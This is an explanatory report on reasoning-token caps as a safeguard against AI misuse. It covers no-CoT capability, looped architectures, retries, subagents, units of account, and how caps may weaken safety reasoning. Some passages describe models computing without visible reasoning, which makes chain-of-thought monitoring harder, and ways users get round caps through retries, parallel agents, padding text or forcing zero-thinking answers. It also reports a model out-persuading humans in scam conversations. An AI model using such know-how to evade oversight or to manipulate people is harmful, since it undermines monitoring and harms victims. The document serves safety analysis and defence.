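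Direct tests of reasoning support the same conclusion, although the audience was other models. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Rambling?*, switched thinking on and off in models that tried to change another model's answer. When the audience couldn't see the reasoning, turning thinking on changed the success rate by −8.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −2.4 for Qwen3-32B and +1.7 for a small Hunyuan model. In a further test, showing the reasoning raised the success rate from 46.3% to 65.8%, but showing meaningless filler of the same length raised it to 62.3%. The length of the reasoning seems to have affected the audience more than its logic did, though people may react differently.

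Planning ability may not matter much for persuading people either. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), humans planned better than OpenAI's o3 when success depended on working out what the other person knew and wanted, but o3 did better at open-ended persuasion of real people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), however, finds no consistent difference in persuasiveness between models and humans across the studies it combines. It also finds no consistent effect of which model the researchers used, though it had few studies to compare.

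Fraud can last for weeks and still need little reasoning at any one moment. In romance-baiting scams, criminals befriend victims by text message before steering them into fake investments. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders and found that 87% of the labour went into making contact and building trust (*Love, Lies, and Language Models*, 2025). They then had 22 volunteers chat for a week with both a human and a model posing as one. The volunteers complied with 46% of the model's requests and 18% of the human's.

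The sample was small, and the model's effort setting did not vary. But the work consisted of brief, friendly messages, which a model can write with little or no reasoning. A token budget for each reply would hardly interfere with this work, and a budget for the whole conversation would also cut off lonely people who talk to a chatbot every day.

### How much ordinary use a cap would touch

The cost to routine users depends on what they ask for:

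share of routine success lost = sum over all uses of (share of use × share of success lost)

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) found that practical guidance, looking up information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations on ChatGPT's consumer plans. Programming accounted for only 4.2% of messages. If a cap lowered success at programming by 20% to 40%, as a limit of 1 million tokens might do on the coding benchmarks, it would affect about 1% to 2% of all messages. This estimate is probably too high, because few programming questions in a chat window need close to a million tokens. If the cap also lowered success at the three main uses by 1%, it would affect another 0.8% of messages.

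These figures can understate how much useful service a cap would remove, because they describe consumers in 2024 and 2025 and count every message equally. A coding agent that spends 10 million tokens on one job uses as much as 10,000 chats of 1,000 tokens each. Customers who depend on such agents send a small share of messages but pay for a large share of the computing. An operator that sells mainly to programmers could lose a substantial part of its useful service under a cap that most ChatGPT users would never notice.

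The effect of a cap also depends on how much reasoning it removes, as medical use shows. HealthBench scores barely depend on long reasoning, but *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests, finds that models trained to reason usually beat otherwise similar models without that training. The exceptions were Mistral's Ministral models, whose reasoning versions did worse. A moderate cap would probably leave most medical answers as good as before, but removing reasoning altogether might make them worse.

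### Capping only flagged topics or accounts

An operator can avoid most of these drawbacks by capping only suspicious requests. A classifier, a program that sorts requests into categories, then separates dangerous uses from routine ones, rather than the cap. Anthropic used the same principle when it diverted some requests for Claude Fable 5 to an older model.

Let t be the share of dangerous requests that the classifier catches and f the share of routine requests that it flags by mistake. If the cap leaves a share d of success on the dangerous requests it applies to and a share r on the routine ones, then:

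dangerous success retained = 1 − t × (1 − d)

routine success retained = 1 − f × (1 − r)

In AISI's hacking example, d is 5 ÷ 30, or 17%. If r is 80%, a cap on everyone would leave 17% of dangerous success and 80% of routine success. If the classifier catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of routine requests, the targeted cap would leave 25% of dangerous success and 99.8% of routine success. Somewhat more attacks would succeed than under a cap on everyone, but ordinary users would lose almost nothing.

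The targeted cap scores slightly worse on the selectivity formula, at 4.0 compared with 4.8. This ratio is higher for a cap that ruins a fifth of routine work than for one that ruins almost none, so an operator should look at both shares and not only their ratio.

A targeted cap affects so few routine users that the operator can make it much tighter. But requests that the classifier misses still get the model's full capability, so the cap cannot reduce dangerous success below 1 − t of its uncapped level, where t is the classifier's catch rate. With a 90% catch rate, a tenth of the dangerous success remains even if the cap makes every flagged attack fail.

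An operator with a good classifier could also refuse flagged requests outright, but wrongly capping a routine request does less harm than wrongly refusing it. If ten of a million requests are dangerous, the classifier above would catch nine and wrongly flag about 10,000 others. Refusal would turn away all 10,000, while a cap that preserves 80% of their success would spoil about 2,000. With a cap, the operator could therefore flag five times as many routine requests for the same total harm to routine users, and a classifier that flags more requests usually catches more dangerous ones.

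This argument works only where a cap lowers the success rate of dangerous requests. If a capped model keeps 97% of its success at recalling facts about a pathogen, capping 90% of those requests still leaves more than 97% of the original success. For biological knowledge, refusing a flagged request is far more effective than answering it with less reasoning.

A targeted cap also depends on the classifier recognising dangerous use. Gressel and colleagues ran romance-baiting conversations through three widely used filters, Meta's Llama Guard 3, Google's Perspective and OpenAI's Moderation API, and none of the conversations were flagged. Each message looked like ordinary kindness. A targeted cap relying on these filters would have had no effect on those conversations (t = 0).

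Judging accounts instead of individual messages might help with romance scams, since an account that courts dozens of people from the same script is more suspicious than any one of its messages. It could also help with hacking, where a defender and a criminal may type identical requests. A verified security company could keep full reasoning while an unknown account was capped. Attackers would respond by stealing or buying trusted accounts, or by splitting an attack into pieces that look like ordinary programming.

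## What a model can still do with no written reasoning

An operator that caps reasoning only on flagged requests can reasonably remove it entirely, so that the model has to begin its answer at once. The model's performance under this condition is called its no-CoT performance (CoT is short for chain of thought). A reasoning cap can't reduce performance below this floor, because the operator has no thinking tokens left to remove. For problems that need working out, the floor was low until September 2026, when it rose sharply. Without writing down any steps, GPT-6 Astra solved about half of the competition mathematics problems that take a person 30 minutes.

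### Why written steps add power

Almost all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. To produce a token, the model passes information through the stack once, from bottom to top. Each layer can do a huge number of calculations in parallel, but it cannot use results from higher layers. A model with 100 layers therefore gets about 100 sequential steps to produce each token, however hard the question is.

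Writing a token gets around this limit. The model reads the token back in at the bottom layer, so a result from the top of the stack becomes the starting point for another pass:

longest chain of dependent steps ≈ layers × tokens written

The 100-layer model performs 100 sequential steps for a one-token answer, but about 200,000 if it writes 2,000 thinking tokens first. A longer prompt does not add sequential steps in the same way, because the model processes prompt tokens in parallel.

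Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems need, makes this idea precise. Suppose one of five cups hides a ball, someone shuffles the cups many times, and the model must say where the ball ends up. With a chain of thought, the model can write down the ball's position after every shuffle, so 1,000 shuffles take 1,000 short steps. Without one, it has to combine the shuffles inside its layers. It could merge shuffles 1 and 2 into one equivalent shuffle, merge 3 and 4 at the same time, and so on, which halves the list each round. A thousand shuffles then take ten rounds, and a million take 20. The number of rounds keeps growing slowly with the number of shuffles, but the number of layers is fixed.

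Theorists have proved that a transformer with fixed depth and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in a class called TC0 if it answers without written reasoning. These are roughly the problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve for inputs of any length. The cup problem lies outside this class if TC0 is smaller than NC1, the next class up, as most theorists believe. How much a chain of thought raises this limit depends on its length. If the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the gain is small. If it grows in proportion to the input's length, a transformer can solve the cup problem. If it can grow as any polynomial of the input's length, a transformer can solve every problem in P, the class that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

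These theorems are of little use for predicting performance on a particular task, because they concern inputs that grow forever and a real question has a fixed size. If each round of merging took five layers, a 100-layer model could complete 20 rounds and track a million shuffles without writing anything. The theory allows for such a model but gives no reason to expect that training would produce one. Similarly, the positive results prove that suitable weights exist, not that any real model has them. The results also concern methods that are right for every input, whereas a model that remembers a similar problem or guesses well may be right most of the time. The theory explains why removing reasoning hurts long calculations in which each step depends on the last, but an operator has to test a model to learn the length at which it starts to fail.

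### About three minutes of human work

*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould and Woodruff) tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks. The questions covered mathematics, coding, general knowledge, tool use and topics related to AI safety. Prompts and restrictions on the output format kept the models from writing any reasoning before their answers.

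The researchers gave each model a 50% time horizon, using METR's method for agents. They fitted a curve that relates success to the time a person needs, which can be written as:

success rate at human time t = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^a)

Here h is the horizon, and a sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the success rate is one half.

Human time means the average time a person takes with a calculator, paper and pencil but no language model. Some benchmarks already had these times, and the researchers ran small trials for others. For the rest, Claude Opus 4.7 estimated them after seeing examples of how long people took.

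GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes. The best models' horizon had doubled every 373 days since 2019 (95% confidence interval: 167 to 691 days). The trend stayed roughly the same when the researchers used only questions with measured human times. If it continued, the horizon would reach about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030.

A second measure of difficulty, more directly relevant to caps, is how many thinking tokens a model needs to answer a question. The researchers had OpenAI's o3-mini, an earlier reasoning model, try each question eight times and recorded the fewest thinking tokens that led to a correct answer. With no written reasoning, GPT-5.5 had a 50% chance of correctly answering questions for which o3-mini needed about 1,500 tokens. An operator therefore cannot assume that a reasoning budget of zero puts a problem out of a model's reach just because an older model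 had to reason about it at length.

The confidence interval for the three-minute figure runs from 50 seconds to about an hour. Some of the questions test factual recall, so correct answers to them are not evidence of reasoning. But answering immediately is unusual for a reasoning model, and better prompts might raise its score, so Ward and colleagues treat their result as a lower bound.

Their estimate is close to an earlier one for mathematics alone. In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, Greenblatt found a horizon of 3.5 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and a doubling time of nine months. Greenblatt had Opus 4.5 estimate how long the median AIME participant would take, so these times are also rough.

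Models allowed to reason in writing had been improving faster. Ward and colleagues cite a doubling time of 182 days for such agents on software tasks, about half the figure for models without written reasoning. The tasks differ, but the comparison suggests that written reasoning accounted for a growing share of what models could do. On that trend, a reasoning cap of zero would remove more capability from each new model, even as models slowly improved at working without written reasoning.

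### GPT-6 Astra breaks the trend

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a much faster rise. AISI measured a no-CoT horizon of 30.9 minutes for Astra on competition mathematics, compared with 3.6 minutes for the previous flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol. This increase of 3.1 doublings would have taken more than three years at one doubling every 373 days, and more than two years at Greenblatt's faster rate.

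AISI warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems during training, which would inflate the result, and that AISI had little time for testing. AISI's later figure is slightly higher. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), gives about 40 minutes for Astra and at most about 6 minutes for the models AISI had tested before. These are estimates of how long students who are good at competition mathematics would take, so most people would need longer.

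OpenAI also found in its own tests that Astra could do far more without reasoning than earlier models could, including on tasks where the model must immediately give a number and so can't work through the problem in its visible answer.

In September 2026, researchers also ran Astra on 37 benchmarks from Ward and colleagues' suite. Astra scored at least 98% on ten, compared with four for GPT-5.5. This left too few hard, long tasks to show where Astra starts to fail. On the 31 benchmarks with short answers, the fitted horizon was 2.5 hours, with a confidence interval that had a lower bound of 13 minutes and no meaningful upper bound.

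To get a more useful number, the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the horizon to 19 minutes, with an interval of 8 minutes to an hour. When they instead left out the benchmarks Astra had nearly perfected, they got 9 minutes. Their best guess is 15 to 40 minutes. The imaginary failures are hard to justify, because Astra's results on the longest real tasks do not suggest a sudden drop to zero. A safer conclusion is that the horizon is probably above 8 minutes and that a single number describes Astra poorly.

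One reason is that Astra's success rate falls very slowly as tasks get longer. In the fit without imaginary tasks, a is only 0.28, so the horizon is 2.5 hours at a 50% success rate but one minute at 80%. With the imaginary tasks, the horizon is 19 minutes at 50% and 1.5 minutes at 80%. Without reasoning, Astra is therefore much more useful to an attacker who needs only one success than to a customer who needs it to be right every time.

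The gains also differ greatly between subjects:

| Benchmark, without reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| CyBashBench (security, multiple choice) | 100% | 100% |
| Test case prediction (software) | 54% | 98% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64% | 89% |
| NL2Bash (turning instructions into shell commands) | 77% | 85% |
| Codeforces (competitive programming) | 54% | 79% |
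| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 1% | 55% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (arithmetic grid puzzles) | 3% | 15% |

Astra's horizon on competition mathematics alone was about 24 minutes, which fits AISI's estimate. Both tests use competition problems, so their agreement does not rule out that Astra had seen some of them before. Astra did worst on grid puzzles, where every entry constrains the others and a solver normally has to try possibilities and backtrack.

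### Chains of facts

Questions that link several facts test dependent steps more directly. In one small experiment, a researcher wrote 24 questions, put each to Astra and Sol at least 20 times, and told them to answer immediately. OpenAI's service reported zero thinking tokens for every answer. Many of the questions were new, so the models are unlikely to have memorised the answers.

Several of them asked for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor is the namesake of an airport that serves a capital city on a river. The versions differed in how far back the chain began:

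| Starting point | Steps to the answer | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital city | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| The river | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| Another city on the river | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| Albert Einstein, who was born in that other city | 6 | 20% | 0% |

Astra's accuracy fell from 62% to 20% when it first had to recall Einstein's birthplace, which is an easy fact. Astra seems to have run out of sequential steps rather than lacked the knowledge. The last row comes from only 20 attempts per model, but a drop this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

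A person who knew all the facts could answer the longest version in under two minutes. Astra usually fails at it, even though it solves many mathematics problems that take people half an hour. The time a person needs is therefore an unreliable guide to what a model can do without written reasoning. A mathematics problem may take a person a long time because the right idea is hard to find, and a model that finds it immediately may need few further steps.

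Both models also failed every attempt to decode a short message in a letter cipher. The questions are artificial, however, and nobody has worked out how many such steps a dangerous task requires.

### Computation that a token count misses

Some of Astra's improvement may come from recurrent depth, also called looping, in which a model runs its layers more than once per token. Raschka's example is Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open-weight model that runs each token through its 22 layers, then runs the result through the same layers again. This takes about as much compute as running a 44-layer model, but the model stores the weights of only 22 layers.

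Looping adds a term to the earlier formula:

longest chain of dependent steps ≈ layers × passes × tokens written

A thinking budget limits only the number of tokens. A model that runs its 22 layers twice per token gets a chain of about 22,000 steps from 500 tokens, while a model that runs the same layers once per token needs 1,000 tokens to get as many. Only the first would stay within a 500-token cap. In some designs, a small learned component also chooses the number of passes through the layers for each token, so two answers of equal length can involve different amounts of computation.

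If an operator can set how many passes a model makes, capping that number could lower the no-CoT floor. One research model with 3.5 billion parameters has two opening layers, four layers that repeat and two closing layers, and its operator can set the number of repeats. With 8 repeats a token goes through 36 layers, and with 64 it goes through 260. According to Raschka, the model's score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, mostly levels off after about eight repeats, while its scores on grade-school mathematics and programming benefit from more. Nanbeige always makes two passes, so its operator has no equivalent setting.

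Two passes do not remove the theoretical limit, because twice a fixed number of layers is still a fixed number. But they could help with chains of facts by more than the doubling suggests. Suppose an ordinary model works out the name of a city in its 60th layer, but retrieves facts about that city in its 20th. By the time it has the name, it has already passed the layer it needs. A looped model runs that layer again on its second pass. This would explain some of the gap between Astra and Sol, but it is a hypothesis.

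It is also uncertain whether Astra is looped. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, writes that OpenAI used looping in part of the model and that the company's researchers said they had limited its use. Axios reports in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that OpenAI disputed The Information's original report. OpenAI acknowledged that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but said this was unintentional.

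OpenAI's chief scientist said that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Raschka thinks it highly likely that Astra uses looping, but points out that the statement would also be true of a model with twice as many ordinary layers.

Raschka argues that making a model larger has much the same effect as looping it. Any extra layer adds computation before the next token, and a token count doesn't measure that computation, whether the layer has its own weights or shares them. In OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, for example, the smaller Luna uses about 80% more tokens than Sol to reach similar results. An operator therefore has reason to expect any large model, looped or not, to remain highly capable with no written reasoning.

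OpenAI's later research supports both explanations. Pachocki (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, reports that some architecture changes improve reasoning without a written chain of thought, as does lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, also finds a strong correlation between a model's perplexity after pre-training and what the finished model can do without written reasoning. Pre-training consists of lowering perplexity, so this floor on capability should keep rising as developers build better models, even if none of those models uses looping.

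### What a cap of zero removes and what it leaves

Cutting Astra's reasoning to zero would remove most of its ability to solve problems that need trial and error or a long series of intermediate results. It would also make Astra less reliable on problems it can still sometimes solve. The cap would have much less effect on work that depends on knowledge or a short piece of code. Without reasoning, Astra answers 89% of graduate-level science questions correctly and turns 85% of plain instructions into working shell commands.

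The effect on hacking is harder to predict. A single command may need no reasoning, but an attack on a company network requires a plan that the agent revises as it learns more. None of the 37 benchmarks in the Astra rerun includes such an attack, so an operator would have to test the agent on one with reasoning disabled to find out how far it gets.

It should do this before releasing the model. If the model is already too dangerous with no reasoning, the thinking budget cannot be cut any further, and the operator needs a different safeguard. OpenAI has said it has no plans to let developers turn off Astra's reasoning, but users can still get it to answer without reasoning. The researchers who reran the benchmarks chose low effort and told Astra to answer from recall, and it used no thinking tokens in any of about 71,000 samples.

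Users may be able to slightly improve a model's performance without written reasoning by adding meaningless text to their prompts. When the researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 to each question, Astra's score on competition mathematics rose from 77% to about 89%. The extra tokens may let the model do more calculations in parallel, but they do not increase the number of steps it can do in sequence. Adding the numbers made little difference on most of the other benchmarks they tried.

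A larger difference between these tests and a real cap is that most of the tests prevented the model from writing any working. A model with a thinking budget of zero can still write its working in the visible answer, so it could do much better than its no-CoT score on tasks that need written working.

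## What a cap must count besides thinking tokens

A model allowed no thinking tokens can still reason in its visible answer, call tools, try again and, in some services, hand parts of the job to other agents. A thinking budget counts none of this. OpenAI's guide to its agent records, *Observability and usage*, gives a sample record of 5,000 input tokens and 900 output tokens, 200 of them for reasoning. A cap on thinking would cover only those 200 tokens, about 3% of the total.

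### Working in the visible answer

A model can keep reasoning after its thinking section closes because the markers around that section only show where it begins and ends. Raschka points out that a model trained without the markers would probably do about as well.

*Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen3-8B, whose thinking can be switched on and off, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model with no thinking mode. The table shows accuracy, with average response length in brackets.

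| Test | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B, thinking off | Qwen3-8B, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 60% (703 tokens) | 83% (958) | 93% (4,384) |
| AIME 2024 | 7% (1,729) | 24% (4,062) | 63% (11,395) |
| GPQA | 30% (775) | 48% (1,365) | 59% (7,451) |

On the AIME problems, Qwen3-8B wrote over a third as many tokens with thinking off as with thinking on. Some of its visible answers contained rechecking words such as "wait", which the Qwen2.5 model never used. A judge model found reasoning in 92% to 100% of the answers from three Qwen3 models with thinking off. Qwen3 is also newer than Qwen2.5, so visible reasoning may not explain all of its lead.

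Further training can change how much a model reasons with thinking turned off. Liu and Honavar (2026), in *Thinking Leakage*, examined three small models whose scores on competition mathematics had risen after extra training with thinking off. They found a direction in the models' internal activity that separates the "on" and "off" modes, and the training had shifted the "off" mode towards the "on" mode. Reversing this shift removed 42% to 79% of the gains. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) also attributes much of the improvement to thinking behaviour that reappears in the "off" mode. An operator that relies on a thinking budget of zero therefore has to count the tokens in the answer as well.

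### The NoThinking study

Ma, He and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known test of a reasoning model without its thinking section, in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a larger relative of the 7-billion-parameter model that Oladri and colleagues tested. In their NoThinking condition, they filled the thinking section with a sentence stating that the thinking was finished, and the model then wrote its solution. They compared this with normal thinking on seven sets of problems in mathematics, programming and formal theorem proving.

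On the two theorem-proving sets, NoThinking did about as well as thinking while using less than a third as many tokens, so a thinking budget of zero would have removed almost no capability there. On the other sets it did worse on a single attempt, but it caught up when both conditions had enough attempts and a problem counted as solved if any attempt was right.

The researchers then matched the token use by making the model give a final answer immediately when a response reached its limit. With about 700 tokens per response on AMC 2023, a mathematics competition, NoThinking scored 51.3% and thinking scored 28.9%. At around 3,500 tokens, thinking did better on a single attempt, but NoThinking did better with two or more. On programming problems, however, thinking did better on single attempts even with small budgets, perhaps because skipping the thinking section saved few tokens.

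Later work traces much of this result to interrupted reasoning, which also made Skywork-R1V3 score lower under a tight limit than with thinking off. In *The Coupling Tax*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3 models one limit for thinking and answer together. On grade-school mathematics with a limit of 512 tokens, Qwen3-8B scored 93.1% with thinking off and 56.9% with thinking on. The thinking runs that finished were 99% correct, but almost two thirds did not finish. Thinking caught up on these problems only at a limit of 2,048 tokens, and at that limit it still scored lower on MATH-500, with 54.8% against 68.4%. Larger models wrote longer chains of thought, so a tight limit interrupted them more often.

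Neither study shows that reasoning is useless, because a model with thinking off still writes a short worked solution.

### How many attempts restore the original chance

Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. The chance that it fails is 1 − p. If attempts are independent, the chance that k of them all fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times, so:

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

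Suppose a cap halves p, the chance that one attempt succeeds, from 20% to 10%. Two capped attempts give a 19% chance (1 − 0.9²) of at least one success, and three give 27%, which is more than the original 20%. Ten uncapped attempts give an 89% chance, and a user needs 22 capped attempts to match that.

To find the number for any p, set the two chances equal:

capped attempts per original attempt = log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − p/2)

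| Success rate before the cap | After the cap | Capped attempts per original attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 2.0 |
| 20% | 10% | 2.1 |
| 50% | 25% | 2.4 |
| 90% | 45% | 3.9 |

For rare successes, halving the success rate roughly doubles the number of attempts needed, but it may not raise the total number of tokens used. One success takes 1/p attempts on average, so the tokens spent per success are the tokens per attempt divided by p. If the cap in the example also cuts an attempt from 20,000 tokens to 5,000, each success takes 50,000 tokens on average instead of 100,000, even though each attempt is half as likely to succeed.

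If a cap lowers p, the chance that one attempt succeeds, from 20% to 0.1%, a user needs about 223 attempts to regain the original 20% chance. If p falls to zero, no number of attempts is enough. AISI found that success on a given hacking task climbs steeply over a narrow range of token budgets, so a cap set below that range pushes p close to zero, while one set within it may only halve p.

### Someone has to recognise the success

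The formula gives the chance that at least one attempt produces a correct result. The extra attempts are worth much less if the user can't tell which result is correct.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, used published records of repeated sampling to compare how often a model produces a right answer with how often a vote among its attempts selects one. A small Llama model made 256 attempts at each problem in MATH-500. At least one attempt was right for 88% of the problems, but the most common answer was right for only 45%, and this figure hardly rose after about 64 attempts. Where the most common answer is wrong, more attempts make it more certain to win the vote. Ma and colleagues saw a similar gap on the 2025 AIME, where at least one NoThinking attempt was right for 53.7% of problems, while their best method of choosing an answer got 33.3%.

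Retrying until an answer passes a check is less reliable when the check lets some wrong answers through. Suppose a model writes a correct program in 20% of attempts, and in another 5% writes a wrong one that still passes a limited set of tests. If the user retries until a program passes, that program will be correct 80% of the time. If a cap halves the rate of correct programs but leaves the rate of false passes unchanged, this drops to 67%, and more retries won't raise it. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) reports experiments in which weaker models produced more false passes, and some could not match a single attempt by a stronger model with any number of tries.

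Attackers can tell unusually reliably whether an attempt worked. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath et al., 2026) calls offensive success "self-certifying", because a working exploit shows that the attack succeeded. A patch is harder to verify, because it may block one version of an attack and leave others open. If a cap doesn't count repeated attempts, attackers can therefore use retries to regain more of the success they lost to the cap than defenders can. This advantage is smaller against a real target, where failed attempts may set off alarms or lock an account.

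### Attempts at one task, averages over many

CWE-bench also shows the effect of using an average success rate in the formula. Eleven agents each made four attempts to find and repair flaws in 250 software projects, without being told what the flaws were.

| Agent | One attempt | Four attempts, by the formula | Four attempts, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.1% | 98.8% | 79.2% |
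| GPT-6 Astra | 64.2% | 98.4% | 72.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57.6% | 96.8% | 73.6% |

Astra repaired 138 projects on every attempt and 68 on none, so retries could help with only the other 44. DeepSeek's results varied between attempts on 92 projects. Over four attempts, it did slightly better than Astra, at about a hundredth of the cost per attempt. The success rate on one attempt is therefore not enough to predict how much a user gains from retries.

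Bay and Yearick prove that the formula gives an upper limit when success rates differ between tasks. If a model succeeds 40% of the time on half the tasks and never on the rest, its average success rate is 20%. Using that average, the formula gives an 89% success rate after ten attempts, but the true rate is just under 50%. Attempts at the same problem can still be close to independent. In five separate sessions with the small Llama model, the success rate on a given problem barely changed. The formula works well there, provided p is the success rate on that particular problem.

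An operator should therefore run the capped model many times on each dangerous task. If c of N runs succeed, the standard estimate for k attempts, which *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) sets out, is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain at least one success:

estimate = 1 − C(N − c, k) ÷ C(N, k)

C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of N. With two successes in ten runs, 56 of the 120 possible groups of three contain no success, so the estimated chance of at least one success in three attempts is 53%.

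### Further turns and tool calls

A further turn differs from a fresh attempt because the model can see its earlier work. McFadyen and colleagues' results on Humanity's Last Exam suggest that this helps most when the model also receives new information, such as an error message.

When a model gets no new information between attempts, starting afresh often works better than continuing from earlier work. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compared the two approaches on the 2025 AIME with three models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, and separate attempts with a majority vote did better with every model. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) reports that several short chains of thought were about 22% more accurate than one extended chain for the same 16,000 tokens. A limit on the length of a single chain therefore still allows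 several shorter attempts, which may be a better use of the tokens.

Tools can also do work that token counts don't measure. A model that cannot multiply 4,738 by 6,259 on its own can have a program do it for a few dozen tokens. OpenAI's release announcement, *GPT‑5.6* (2026), describes a feature that lets a model write and run small programs to coordinate its tools and filter the results, so that tool-heavy tasks need fewer tokens and model calls. As such features spread, the same token budget will cover more work.

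### Modes that run several agents at once

The same announcement introduced a setting called ultra, which coordinates four agents in parallel by default. It uses more tokens than a single agent in order to get better results sooner.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol with ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 88.8% | 91.9% |
| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online) | 90.4% | 92.2% |
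| SEC-Bench Pro (demonstrating software flaws) | 71.2% | 74.3% |

The gain on SEC-Bench Pro is modest, at about three points. The formula gives 99% for four independent attempts at equally difficult tasks, but these tasks differ in difficulty and the agents divide up work as well as repeating it. These results come from a model with its full reasoning. OpenAI did not publish the same comparison for a capped model, which fails more often and so could gain more from extra agents.

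Developers can build similar systems themselves. In OpenAI's service, a main agent can create subagents, which can create more. By default, three subagents can work at once, and there is no fixed limit on how many a run creates. If each call has a thinking budget of 10,000 tokens, a main agent and three subagents that make 50 calls each can use 2 million thinking tokens on one job without exceeding the budget on any call. A time limit would also miss most of this work. OpenAI's published running times for ultra cover only the main agent, while its token totals include all four.

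### Per call, per task, per account or across the service

A cap needs a unit of account, meaning the thing whose tokens the provider adds up before comparing the total with a limit.

| Unit | What it catches | What it misses | What the provider needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call | Long thinking and, if counted, long answers | Further turns, repeated attempts, other agents | A token counter on the server |
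| One task | All calls, turns and agents that belong to the task | New attempts that count as separate tasks | An identifier that follows the task through every call and agent |
| One user account | Repeated attempts and parallel tasks by one customer | Work spread over several accounts or providers | Reliable identities and a running total for each |
| The whole service | All computation, including extra passes through a model's layers | Who used it and for what | Records of hardware use |

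Per-call limits are the easiest to enforce and inspect. In *The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi proposes that developers declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can set for one call, and test for dangerous capabilities at the largest budget they offer. The proposal also notes that one agent task can involve hundreds of calls. The declared budget therefore does not describe what an agent can do unless the developer also states how many calls the agent may make.

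A limit per task suits long attacks much better, but it requires prompt and complete usage counts. OpenAI's agent records contain the right kind of data, with usage listed separately for the main agent and each subagent, but the company describes these figures as "best-effort". They can be missing or change after the work is done, which is acceptable for a cost report but not for a limit. Agents running in parallel can also exceed the limit together. If a task has 100,000 tokens left and four agents each begin a call that may use 50,000, each call is within the limit when it starts, but together they can use 200,000. The provider can prevent this by reserving the maximum for each call in advance and returning what the agent does not use.

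A cap on each account's total use covers repeated attempts, but the provider must then decide who the user is. One account may belong to a student and another to a company whose product serves 10,000 people. A limit low enough to restrain a single attacker would shut that product down, so the provider would need the company to pass on an identifier for each of its users.

A limit on the whole service gives the most complete count of tokens but restricts any one person the least. If an operator cut its daily total from 10 trillion tokens to 5 trillion, an attack that needs 100 million tokens would use 0.002% of the new total. Unless the operator also limited individual users, the cut would mostly make people wait longer for responses.

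The choice of unit also determines what the operator has to test. In AISI's example, a model succeeds at 5% of attempts with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. A cap of 2 million per task, combined with an allowance of 50 million per account, permits 25 attempts. If every task had the same 5% chance of success on each attempt, 25 attempts would give the account a 72% chance of solving a given task, more than twice the 30% chance from one long attempt. If the model instead always solved 5% of tasks and never solved the rest, 25 attempts at each task would still solve only 5%. The average success rate for single attempts is the same in both cases, so the operator has to test the success rate over 25 attempts as well.

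## How less reasoning changes a model's safety behaviour

A reasoning cap limits what a model can do for an attacker, but it can also make the model easier to misuse. Many models use their chain of thought to decide whether to refuse a request and which instructions to trust, and a cap may cut this reasoning short.

### Safety rules in the chain of thought

Deliberative alignment, a training method introduced by OpenAI researchers, teaches a model to reason about safety rules before it answers. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes the steps. The developer gives a strong reasoning model a request and the relevant safety rules, and the model writes a chain of thought and a response. The developer then deletes the rules but keeps the request, reasoning and response. A reward model, which scores responses, filters out poor examples, and the developer trains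 the final model on the rest.

The final model isn't shown the rules in these examples, so it has to learn to recall them while it reasons. Someone who asks how to open a locked phone may own it or have stolen it. The model might recall a rule about theft, look for signs of who owns the phone, and decide how much to explain. With a budget of 30 thinking tokens, it might have to answer before it recalls the rule.

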